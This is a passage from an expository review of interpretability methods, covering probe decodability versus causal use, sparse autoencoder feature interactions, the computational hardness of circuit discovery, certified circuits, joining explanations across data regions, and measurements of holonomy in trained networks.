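A thorough search can make the last explanation more likely but cannot prove it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one. The two look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

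### Decodable and used

A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The layer it reads may not cause the refusal, because an earlier layer could influence both that layer's activations and the refusal. Even if intervening on the layer changes how often the model refuses, the experiment shows this only for the interventions and prompts it tested.

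Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a task with a known formula. Their networks received a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and had to give that digit of $N$ in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For example, 47 in base 5 is 142, because 47 = 1×25 + 4×5 + 2. The digit at position 1 is 4. To find it, the formula divides 47 by 5 to get 9.4, rounds down to 9, and takes the remainder when 9 is divided by 5, which is 4.

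Three ten-layer transformers were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of $N$ and $B$ that they had not seen in training. Linear probes seemed to find the stages of the formula. At the token for $D$, the probes read $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 means perfect prediction. They read the final answer late in the network, at the output tokens, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. Predicting the same quantities directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$ gave an $R^2$ of only 0.25 to 0.50.

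To test whether the network used the quotient at the $D$ token, the researchers replaced what the output tokens read from that token with the corresponding information from a different prompt. If the output tokens were reading the quotient, a replacement from a prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer.

| What differed in the other prompt | Kept the original answer | Switched to the other prompt's answer |
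|---|---|---|
| $N$ only | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ only | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ only | 0% | 99.84% |

The output tokens evidently used the information about which digit to give, but not the quotient stored alongside it. Darade and Thorat searched for the connections the network needed and found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output tokens by mostly separate routes. They did not work out how the output tokens combine the three numbers, so they don't claim that the network never computes the formula.

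A probe could decode some of the quantities almost as well before training as after it, so the problem with the random-weight layer also occurs in a real architecture. Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy would therefore have given a useful warning, but only the patching experiment could show what information the output tokens used.

Training on a task doesn't reliably remove information that the task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy compared networks whose task required a linguistic property with networks whose task didn't. Probes read the property about equally well from both.

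Larger models show a similar separation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which features in Gemma-2-2B contributed to a probe for toxic language and which to the next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe reduced its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the next token changed that token every time but left the probe's average score at 101.8.

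Some of this contrast comes from the method, which selected each set of features for its influence on one of the two results. The separation was also weaker for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases. A model that doesn't use toxicity to choose the next token may still use it a few tokens later.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) tested a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The features the probe weighted most heavily overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's output. Removing features common to both groups reversed the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. The probe had picked up some of the features the model uses, but its weights alone didn't identify which ones.

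A probe can read a result at times when the network is not using it. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning work through nested expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)" one step at a time. They measured how few random dimensions were enough to separate the true cases from the false ones with a flat boundary. For each part of an expression, the cases became much easier to separate just before the model wrote that part's value, and again when a later step required the value. In between, separability fell almost to chance level, while trained linear probes stayed above 90% accuracy for the next two steps.

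Chun and colleagues distinguish between information that the model has retained and information that is ready for use. The timing fits that account, and the pattern persisted when they stopped the model from rewriting the earlier values at each step. But the fact that information is easy to separate doesn't prove that the model uses it.

### Probe accuracy and performance

If probes detect information that models use, models with more accurate probes should tend to perform better. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this for grammar in 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The grammatical structure of a sentence is a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. One of the paper's probes applies a linear map to the activations and uses the squared distance between two words' mapped activations to estimate how many links separate the words.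 The predicted structure is the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

One study compared the accuracy of three syntax probes on 32 models with the models' performance on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the model should give a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The accuracy of the distance probe explained about 5% of the variation in performance across models, which was not statistically significant, and the other two probes did no better. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in the benchmark, there was only one where performance was significantly related to the accuracy of any of the probes.

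They also checked whether the probe found the particular link that each sentence pair tests, such as the one between a subject and its verb. In three of four difficult sets, for most models, whether the probe found the link matched whether the model chose the right sentence only 40–60% of the time. A control probe trained on similarities between word meanings, with no syntax in its labels, predicted performance on irregular word forms.

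The comparison covered only English, and with only 32 models it could have missed a modest relationship. It also involved no interventions, so the models may use grammatical structure that these probes don't capture well. The result is still a good reason to test what a model does rather than rely on a probe's score.

### Properties of the network itself

The probes in the digit experiment read the quotient correctly but still suggested the wrong account of how the network was organised. Training a probe on the organisation directly would not be straightforward, because a probe learns from inputs on which a property differs, and a network's weights are the same for every input. In Seely's feedback networks, for example, the forward and feedback weights either contradict each other or they don't, so every activation vector from one network would have the same label. A probe could score 100%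 by giving that label for any input.

A researcher could instead train a probe on many networks, some with the contradiction and some without. But separately trained networks can store the same information along different directions, so a direction that works in one network may not work in another. The probe would need measurements that don't depend on the choice of coordinates, such as the overall size of the activations at each node. Such a probe might work on Seely's networks, since some nodes in the contradictory ones were nearly inactive, but it would detect only a symptom of the contradiction.

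Some mismatches vary from input to input, such as when two routes through a transformer produce different results. A probe can compare the results if the routes write them along different directions. If both routes write along the same direction, the residual stream contains only the sum. Contributions of 3 and 3 give the same total as 5 and 1, so no probe on that total, linear or nonlinear, can detect whether the results matched.

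## Do the features and circuits that are found add up to the whole computation?

A complete list of a network's features would show which values the network computes with, but not how it uses them. Suppose two networks each have a feature $a$ that is 1 when a text mentions a birthday and 0 otherwise, and a feature $b$ that is 1 when the text mentions a surprise and 0 otherwise. One network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, which is 1 only if both features are present. The other outputs $a+b-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, which is 1 only if exactly one is present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the layer that holds $a$ and $b$ could produce the same dictionary for both networks, with the same coefficients on every text, even though their outputs differ whenever at least one of the features is present.

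### How features combine

An account of the computation therefore has to include interactions between features, and a dictionary of 50,000 features has about 1.25 billion pairs that could interact.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) tested whether interactions between features could explain what SAEs miss. Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its features. The second model had a linear part and a part built from products of pairs of features. To avoid a separate weight for every pair, the second model gave each feature a list of 300 numbers and calculated each interaction from the two features' lists.

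The second model reduced the reconstruction error by about 23%, but the linear part accounted for 95.5% of the correction. Training everything together reduced the error by 41%. Claflin also measured how much the language model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. The linear part alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't need interactions, and a larger or better dictionary might have achieved it.

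Claflin did find one interaction feature that affected formal and emotional vocabulary in a way the two properties didn't explain separately (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence, because Claflin chose that feature from 7,500 for its strong response to the same two properties. The experiment also examined only how one layer stores information, not cycles or how later layers use that information. Adding interaction terms to an SAE would not distinguish the birthday networks, because their activations at that layer are identical.

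Several features can also jointly represent one thing. Goodfire trained SAEs on artificial data containing known shapes, such as spheres and Möbius strips. The SAEs ranged from giving every point on a shape its own feature to describing the whole shape with a few shared features, depending on how many features each reconstruction could use. SAEs trained on real networks fell between these extremes. Grouping features by how their activity was related recovered whole shapes in Llama 3.1 8B.

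The twist in a Möbius strip is an example of a property that depends on a cycle. Any short piece of the strip looks like an ordinary strip, and the twist appears only after a full turn. A feature active on one short piece can't reveal the twist, but a group of features that covers the whole strip could. Even then, as Goodfire points out, we can't tell from the shape what operations the network performs on it.

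A feature or connection can also play different roles in different contexts, as in the earlier example of prose, web text and code. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in an earlier method that traces how features influence one another. The connection strengths were noisy when taken over all inputs, so researchers had to calculate a separate graph for each prompt, and a graph that is correct for one prompt can be wrong for another.

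### One input or every input

A circuit combines edges, so it can explain why the birthday networks differ. But it may reproduce a network's behaviour only on the inputs used to find it. The earlier network that detects whether a triangle has an odd number of negative edges gives a simple example. Its output is $t - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-2)$, where *t* is the number of negative edges. We can try to shrink the network by setting ReLU units to zero.

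| *t* | Full network | *t* alone | *t* and ReLU(*t* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

For a triangle with one negative edge, *t* alone gives the right answer, so it is a good circuit for that input even though it only counts negative edges. Adding one ReLU unit gives a circuit that fails only when all three edges are negative. A test set could easily lack such triangles, and the circuit would then pass even though only the full network is right on every input.

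*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a circuit as *local* if it matches the network on a given finite set of inputs and *global* if it matches on every possible input. These terms describe only which inputs the circuit covers, so either kind of circuit may or may not contain cycles.

### How hard it is to find a small circuit

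The whole network is always a global circuit for its own behaviour, so the hard part is finding a small one. Adolfi and colleagues studied this problem for MLPs, treating each neuron as a separate component.

Suppose we want a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the network's output on one input when all the other neurons are set to zero. We can easily check a proposed circuit by running it once, but finding one is harder, since even 100 neurons have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is *NP-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

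If the circuit has to match on every input, even checking a candidate may be impractical, because 100 yes-or-no inputs have about $10^{30}$ combinations. Finding such a circuit is complete for a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, which contains questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs match?" Researchers could translate the one-input problem into Boolean satisfiability (SAT) and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice, but they can't efficiently translate the all-inputs problem this way unless $\Sigma_2^p$ equals NP, the class that contains SAT.

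| What the researcher wants | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the output | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| A limited set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited set of neurons whose patching produces a chosen output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| The number of circuits of limited size that reproduce the output | #P-complete | #P-hard |
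| A circuit that reproduces the output, with one neuron known to be essential | Polynomial time | Open |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and #P is the counterpart of NP for counting solutions. The search is still hard when restricted to shallow networks. It is also still hard if we accept an approximate answer, at least if we want a guarantee that the circuit is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

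The task in the last row is easy because binary search solves it. If we remove all the neurons one at a time, in a fixed order, the circuit works at the start and fails at the end, so at least one removal must turn a working circuit into a failing one. We can find such a removal by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the range that must contain it. For 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests. The circuit just before that removal works and needs the neuron that is removed next, though many of its other neurons may be unnecessary.

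Adolfi and colleagues suggest that Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which removes edges one by one, sometimes gives useful results because it is good at finding circuits of this kind. Since it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the harder problems in general, which could explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

These worst-case results don't rule out a method that works well on the networks people actually train, which may have structure that makes small circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The difficulty comes from the number of possible circuits and inputs, not from cycles, so even a tool that handled cycles perfectly wouldn't remove it.

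### Circuits with guarantees

It is possible to guarantee something between one input and every input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits that provably match a network throughout a small region around each of several chosen inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$. If $f_G$ is the network and $f_C$ is the circuit, with everything outside it held at fixed values, they require

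$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of some } x_j.$$

Each region contains infinitely many inputs, so testing samples can't prove this. Hadad and colleagues instead join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They use a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a whole region. Their method starts with the full network and goes through the components one at a time, removing each only if the verifier confirms that the difference stays below $\delta$.

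They compared this with the same procedure using ordinary tests on sampled inputs. The components were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for the other three image datasets.

| Dataset | Average size, sampling | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
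| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

**On every dataset, more than half of the circuits found by sampling failed somewhere in the region.** The certified circuits never failed and were only slightly larger. But sampling took less than a second, and the certificates cover only small changes to chosen images.

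A second type of certificate covers the values that replace activations outside the circuit. Researchers usually choose zero or an average, and a different choice could make the circuit fail. Hadad and colleagues certified circuits for every set of replacement values that the network could produce from inputs in a given region. Only 33–63% of circuits found with zeros or averages met this standard. Certifying a CIFAR-10 circuit this way took about 90 minutes.

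A guarantee that a circuit works doesn't mean that it contains no unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose output is 1 when an odd number of its components are 1. A circuit made of three of the components has outputs

$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = x_1, \qquad v_3 = x_1.$$

Since $v_2$ and $v_3$ always cancel, the circuit's output is $x_2$, which is also the full network's output. We can therefore remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together and keep only $v_1$. Testing the components one at a time would not show this, because removing any one of the three breaks the circuit.

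This example does contain an undirected cycle, formed by the paths from $x_1$ to the output through $v_2$ and through $v_3$. Testing either path alone does not reveal that the two cancel. Hadad and colleagues prove that removing components one at a time avoids this problem if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. They show that their certificates have this property under certain conditions, one of which is that the network can produce any mixture of activations taken from different inputs in the region. This is demanding because a network computes its later activations from its earlier ones.

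The certificates concern the circuit's overall output. The CIFAR-10 network has skip connections, so its circuits contain undirected cycles. The verifier accounts for all the paths together without comparing them. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Joining explanations from different data

Researchers who can explain a network only on separate regions of data might hope to join those explanations into one. *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems* (Wang, 2026) studies when this is possible. A researcher first chooses how to summarise the inputs and outputs. In the simplest case, an explanation is a rule that predicts the summarised output from the summarised input. Two explanations are compatible if they agree wherever their regions overlap.

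Suppose a model rates product reviews in English and French, and a researcher scores each review from 0 to 10 for how positive its words are. The model gives reviews with the same score the same rating in both languages, except that it rates English reviews higher when the score is between 4 and 6. One researcher studies all the English reviews and the French reviews outside that range. Another studies all the French reviews and the English reviews outside that range. Each finds a rule that predicts the rating exactly from the score, and the two rules agree on every review that both researchers studied. But no rule based on the score alone works for all the reviews, because an English review with a score of 5 gets a higher rating than a French review with the same score.

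Wang proves exactly when this can happen. The theorem covers explanations without memory, and it assumes that:

- the maps involved are continuous
- the input space is compact, which roughly means closed and bounded
- the summarised outputs form a connected range with more than one value.

Under these conditions, compatible explanations can always be joined if and only if no group of inputs with the same summary is *robustly disconnected*. A group is robustly disconnected if it splits into separate parts and the groups with nearby summaries split in the same way. For example, reviews with a score of 5 split into English and French, and so do reviews with scores of 4.9 and 5.1. If the two parts were connected at every score except 5, continuity would force them to have the same rating at 5 too. In the review example, adding the language to the summary solves the problem.

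Another problem is that real explanations are only approximate, so each pair of regions can share an explanation even when no single explanation fits all of them. Suppose the output is a point in a plane, and three regions with the same summarised input have outputs (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, √3), which form a triangle with sides of length 2. If we accept errors of up to 1.1, the midpoint between any two outputs is a good enough prediction for both, since it is 1 away from each. No prediction works for all three, because even the best one, at the centre of the triangle, is about 1.155 away from each corner.

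Wang uses Helly's theorem, a result about convex sets, to show how many regions we have to check at a time. If the output has *d* dimensions and every group of *d* + 1 regions has a joint explanation within the allowed error, then all the regions together have one. If the output is a single number, checking pairs is enough. For a classifier that gives probabilities for ten classes, we have to check groups of ten. The result applies to the largest error in each region, whereas researchers usually report a probe's average accuracy.

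The regions in this triangle must share one value, but no value suits all of them. The triangle is not a cycle in the sense used for transports, because nothing travels around it and comes back changed. The review example also concerns global structure in general rather than cycles.

Explanations with memory can fail in another way. Wang gives the example of a machine with four states and two inputs, *a* and *b*. The explanation is not allowed to distinguish *a* from *b*.

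| State | On input *a* | On input *b* |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | Outputs 0, stays | Outputs 0, moves to $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | Outputs 1, stays | Outputs 1, stays |
| $s_2$ | Outputs 1, moves to $s_1$ | Outputs 1, moves to $s_1$ |
| $s_3$ | Outputs 1, stays | Outputs 1, moves to $s_2$ |

An explanation of $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ predicts that $s_0$ will always output 0 and the other two will always output 1. An explanation of $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ predicts that all three will always output 1. The two explanations make the same predictions for $s_1$ and $s_2$. But both $s_0$ and $s_3$ can lead to $s_2$, so a joint explanation would have to predict that a machine that reaches $s_2$ will output only 0s and also only 1s.

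The local success in this example is rather weak. A machine that starts in $s_0$ and receives *b* will output 1 on its next step, although the first explanation predicts 0. Wang's definition allows this because an explanation may describe $s_2$ one way as a starting state and another way as a destination. If it had to use the same description for both, the states $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ would have no valid explanation even on their own. The example therefore shows that compatible explanations can fail to join under Wang's definition, but it doesn't show that accurate long-run predictions can fail to join.

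We don't know how often these failures occur in practice. A later set of slides, *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability* (Wang, 2026), lists experiments on transformers as an open question.

### Local changes that spread over repeated cycles

An explanation of one step can also give the wrong impression of what happens over many steps. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, studied two small networks that solve puzzles by applying the same modules repeatedly, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Both keep a low-level state $z_L$ and a high-level state $z_H$, each with a vector for every position in the puzzle. They update these states in turn:

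$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\, z_H + e), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\, z_L),$$

where $e$ encodes the puzzle. Each state returns as an input to later updates, so these networks have directed cycles.

Miyanishi and Morimura added random noise to the vector at one position and measured how much the vectors at all positions changed. They then calculated how much of the total change was in that position's neighbourhood. For mazes, the neighbourhood was the cells within one step along the path. For Sudoku, it was the same 3×3 box, and for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, it was the same coloured object. The table gives the results for the high-level state in TRM.

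| Task | Expected by chance | Within one cycle | Carried to a later cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6% | 58.0% | 3.9% |
| Sudoku | 11.1% | 19.3% | 21.0% |
| ARC-AGI | 31.4% | 75.4% | 43.4% |

In mazes, most of the change stayed nearby within one cycle, but its effect on a later cycle was spread almost as widely as chance would predict. ARC-AGI showed a weaker version of this pattern, and Sudoku didn't show it at all. Miyanishi and Morimura say that local writes build up into broader structure in all three tasks, but these figures don't support such a general claim. The Sudoku result may partly reflect the choice of neighbourhood, since rows and columns constrain the digits as much as boxes do. A low percentage of nearby change can also mean that the effect has become too faint to have a clear pattern, so Miyanishi and Morimura checked how strongly the noise affected the position where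 it was added.

The study measures how far an effect spreads in a directed cycle, not whether the state returns to where it started. It shows that examining only one update could lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion about the high-level state. The designers' labels could also mislead, because the "high-level" state made more concentrated changes within a cycle than the low-level one.

Different piecewise tools also gave different results, and knowing which connections were strong was not enough to predict where a change would have an effect. At each position, Miyanishi and Morimura compared how local the effects of SAE features were with how local the connections were, as measured by derivatives. For TRM, the correlation between the two measures was 0.51 on ARC-AGI but only 0.03 on Sudoku. In a larger model that locates objects in 3D scenes, attention favoured nearby objects in all four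 layers of one module, but patching effects there were no more concentrated than chance.

### Making whole circuits readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid some of these problems by training transformers whose circuits are small enough to read in full. They trained the models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

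The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model's activations were fixed at their averages. For the same performance, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with a similar training loss. Removing the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

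The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

A list of features would include both neurons but not their different roles. Even the list of edges is incomplete, because Gao and colleagues count only weights as edges. Connecting 12 nodes takes at least 11 edges, and the links missing from their count come from the residual stream and from the multiplications inside the attention head.

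In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did, even in the complete model, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This successful prediction is stronger evidence than a good score on the original task, because it was about inputs the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

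The circuits are less separate from the rest of the network than you would expect from their sizes. The main components of the string circuit have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work to understand, and they chose the three they examined because those circuits seemed simple.

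The work concerns the structure of whole circuits and does not test for cycles, though a researcher with every weight in a small circuit could compare two paths inside it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models to match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar change on a second task had a smaller effect. These tests covered only two simple tasks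 in a four-layer model, so they are early evidence that a readable sparse circuit can explain an ordinary network.

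## Has cycle-dependent structure been found in trained networks, and does it matter?

Several studies have measured holonomy in trained networks and found combined transports that differ from the identity. There is much less evidence that this affects what the networks do, and some of the published values may be measurement artifacts.

*Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* separates three questions: whether training produces holonomy, whether the trained network's predictions depend on it, and whether it helps with the task. Each needs its own experiment, because a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the next.

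### A network with built-in transports

A sheaf neural network passes messages along the edges of a graph and applies a learned transport to each message. The transports are part of the network, so a researcher can read the holonomy directly instead of estimating it. The experimenters trained three-layer networks to count the triangles in artificial graphs. Each transport rotated two-dimensional vectors by a learned angle. All three layers used the same rotations, so a message could travel around a triangle.

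Holonomy could in principle help with this task. In a simplified linear version of the network, a node in an isolated triangle gets its own message back after three steps, once from each direction. If the rotations around the triangle add up to $\theta$, one copy returns rotated by $\theta$ and the other by $-\theta$. Their sum is $2\cos\theta$ times the original message, a factor of 2 if the holonomy is the identity and 0 if $\theta$ is 90°. The returning signal therefore carries information about the loop.

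Training produced holonomy. The average size of $\theta$, which the paper calls twist, was about 1° in networks trained on 30 graphs and about 45° in networks trained on 3,000, though it varied a lot between training runs. Random rotations would average 90°.

To find out whether predictions depended on the rotations, the experimenters replaced them in trained networks and left everything else alone. They tried three replacements:

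- rotations that make every cycle consistent, chosen to stay as close as possible to the learned ones
- the learned rotations, shuffled among the edges
- no rotation on any edge.

In networks trained on 1,000 graphs, the replacements raised the mean squared error by 1.53, 1.67 and 1.96 respectively. These are large increases, since always guessing the average count gives an error of about 1. In networks trained on 30 or 100 graphs, the replacements made almost no difference.

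The predictions of networks trained on more graphs therefore depended on which rotation was on which edge. This doesn't show that they depended on holonomy, because making the cycles consistent also changes the individual rotations, which the rest of the network had adapted to. If they did depend on holonomy, removing the twist should have harmed predictions more in networks that had more of it. Among networks trained on the same number of graphs, the amount of twist was not significantly related to the harm from removing it (r = −0.19, p = 0.185).

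Holonomy did not appear to help with the task. Networks trained without rotations, which cannot have holonomy, could count triangles better than networks that learned rotations. A simple regression on the nodes' neighbour counts reached an error of 0.053 after only 30 graphs, so a network could do well without finding any triangles. Giving every node exactly six neighbours removed this shortcut. Networks trained on these graphs still developed twist, but they predicted no better than guessing the average.

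These results come from small networks of one architecture on artificial graphs, but they show that **training can produce holonomy that the task doesn't need**. The question is harder to answer for ordinary networks, which have no transports to read, so researchers have to choose a graph, estimate a transport for each edge, and decide how much holonomy would have appeared anyway.

### What would random data give?

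One set of measurements in a language model comes from *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, which fits translations between neighbouring clusters of contexts in Llama 3.2 3B. It measures a cycle's holonomy $h$ with

$$D = \frac{\|h - I\|_F}{\sqrt{2k}},$$

where $k$ is the number of coordinates in each cluster and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The average value of $D$ was 0.668 at layer 4, 0.430 at layer 12 and 0.607 at layer 20. If $h$ turns every direction by the same angle $\theta$, then $D = \sqrt{1 - \cos\theta}$, so these values correspond to rotations of about 56°, 35° and 51°.

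Random rotations and reflections give a $D$ of about 1, because the average of $\|h - I\|_F^2$ over them is $2k$ (Grant and Wang, 2026, *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*). (The Llama paper gives the range of $D$ as 0 to 1, but a holonomy that reverses every vector scores $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.) Llama's values are well below 1, which means the translations around a cycle partly agree with one another. The paper also reports that its measures change substantially when random coordinate axes replace the fitted ones.

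To judge whether the remaining disagreement is real, we need to know what a perfectly consistent set of clusters would score with the same estimation errors, and a comparison with random rotations doesn't show this. That score would be above zero, because $D$ can't be negative, so errors on different cycles don't average to zero.

Suppose every true holonomy is the identity, but each estimated transport is a planar rotation whose angle is off by 15°, clockwise or counterclockwise at random. The root-mean-square value of $D$ would then be 0.36 for cycles of four edges and 0.52 for cycles of nine. We don't know whether the errors in the Llama study are this large. Its estimates were stable under resampling, but they could still be too high.

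Grant and Wang made a more useful comparison in a different graph. They took 60 facts with five paraphrases each, joined the paraphrases of each fact in a ring, and joined facts of the same type, such as countries and their capitals, in larger rings. This gave 300 nodes, 360 edges and 66 independent cycles. They described the activations of six tokens at each node with eight coordinates, then fitted rotations between neighbouring nodes.

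They randomly reassigned the paraphrases among facts of the same type and refitted all the rotations to see how much holonomy the method would find without any connection to particular facts. The table gives the results for 11 of the cycles, converted to the scale used for Llama.

| Model | Real paraphrases | Shuffled paraphrases | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
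| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Phi-2 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

None of the differences is significant. The shuffled values also roughly match or exceed the highest Llama value. The two studies used different graphs and numbers of coordinates, so the shuffled paraphrases are not a direct control for Llama, but they do show that a value such as 0.67 means little without its own control.

This negative result has limits too. Grant and Wang used only 20 shuffles per model, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. All four models scored slightly higher with the real paraphrases, so there may be a small effect. The shuffling also kept each paraphrase with facts of the same type, so any holonomy that all country-and-capital facts share would appear in both columns.

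Another test suggests that much of the measured holonomy is noise. Grant and Wang repeated the measurement with between two and six tokens per node. The four models scored from 0.77 to 1.09 with two tokens and from 0.55 to 0.70 with six. The true holonomy should not depend on the number of tokens sampled. Fitting a rotation in eight dimensions to six points or fewer leaves some directions undetermined, and whatever the fitting procedure puts there contributes to the measured holonomy. The same method gave almost exactly zero on artificial data where every true holonomy was the identity, so the problem doesn't seem to be a programming error.

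### When the alignment decides the answer

*Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* moves an image classifier's input around a small loop and measures how the surrounding activations rotate (the holonomy). It compares this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of the similarity between two sets of activations that ignores rotations. After alignment, two sets of activations from classifiers of handwritten digits had a CKA of 0.987 out of a maximum of 1, but the measured holonomy was not zero. The paper concludes that networks can look almost identical point by point and still differ along a path.

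This is hard to accept because the measurements are so small. The paper divides its measurements by $2\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the number of dimensions, so random rotations would score about 0.71. Loops of radius 0.1 averaged between about 0.0000004 and 0.000003. In one test, a loop of radius zero, whose input never changed, scored 0.000000308. Real loops in the same network, with radii up to 0.02, scored less, at about 0.00000024.

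The method's written description suggests an explanation. For each step around the loop, the method chooses a set of inputs near the midpoint, subtracts their average, and uses the same set of activations for both ends of the step. The rotation that best aligns a set of points with itself is the identity, so the method as described would give a holonomy of exactly zero for every network. Rounding errors in single-precision arithmetic are around 0.0000001, close to most of the reported values. The code may differ from the description, and rounding alone doesn't explain why holonomy was a thousand times larger in one network than in another in the earlier shifted-digit example. Still, the reported difference between similar networks is not yet good evidence that their geometry differs.

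The paper also tested the alignment with different neighbouring inputs for the two ends of each step. The score rose by 0.222, which is several hundred thousand times the usual value. This version aligns activations from different inputs, so much of the rotation may come from the choice of inputs. The measured holonomy therefore ranges from almost none to a great deal depending on which version of the alignment is used, and neither result clearly describes the network.

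The choice of coordinates raises a similar problem in the Llama study. All the clusters contain vectors from the same residual stream, but the study keeps only the $k$ directions in which each cluster's activations vary most. It scores each fitted translation against a reference calculated from the overlap between the two clusters' directions. If every cluster had the same $k$-dimensional space, the translation and the reference would agree, apart from any shift between the clusters' centres, and every holonomy would be the identity. The measured holonomy therefore depends on which directions the study drops from each cluster. Those directions may reflect real differences between prose and code, but they also depend on the researcher's choice of $k$.

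### How the graph affects the result

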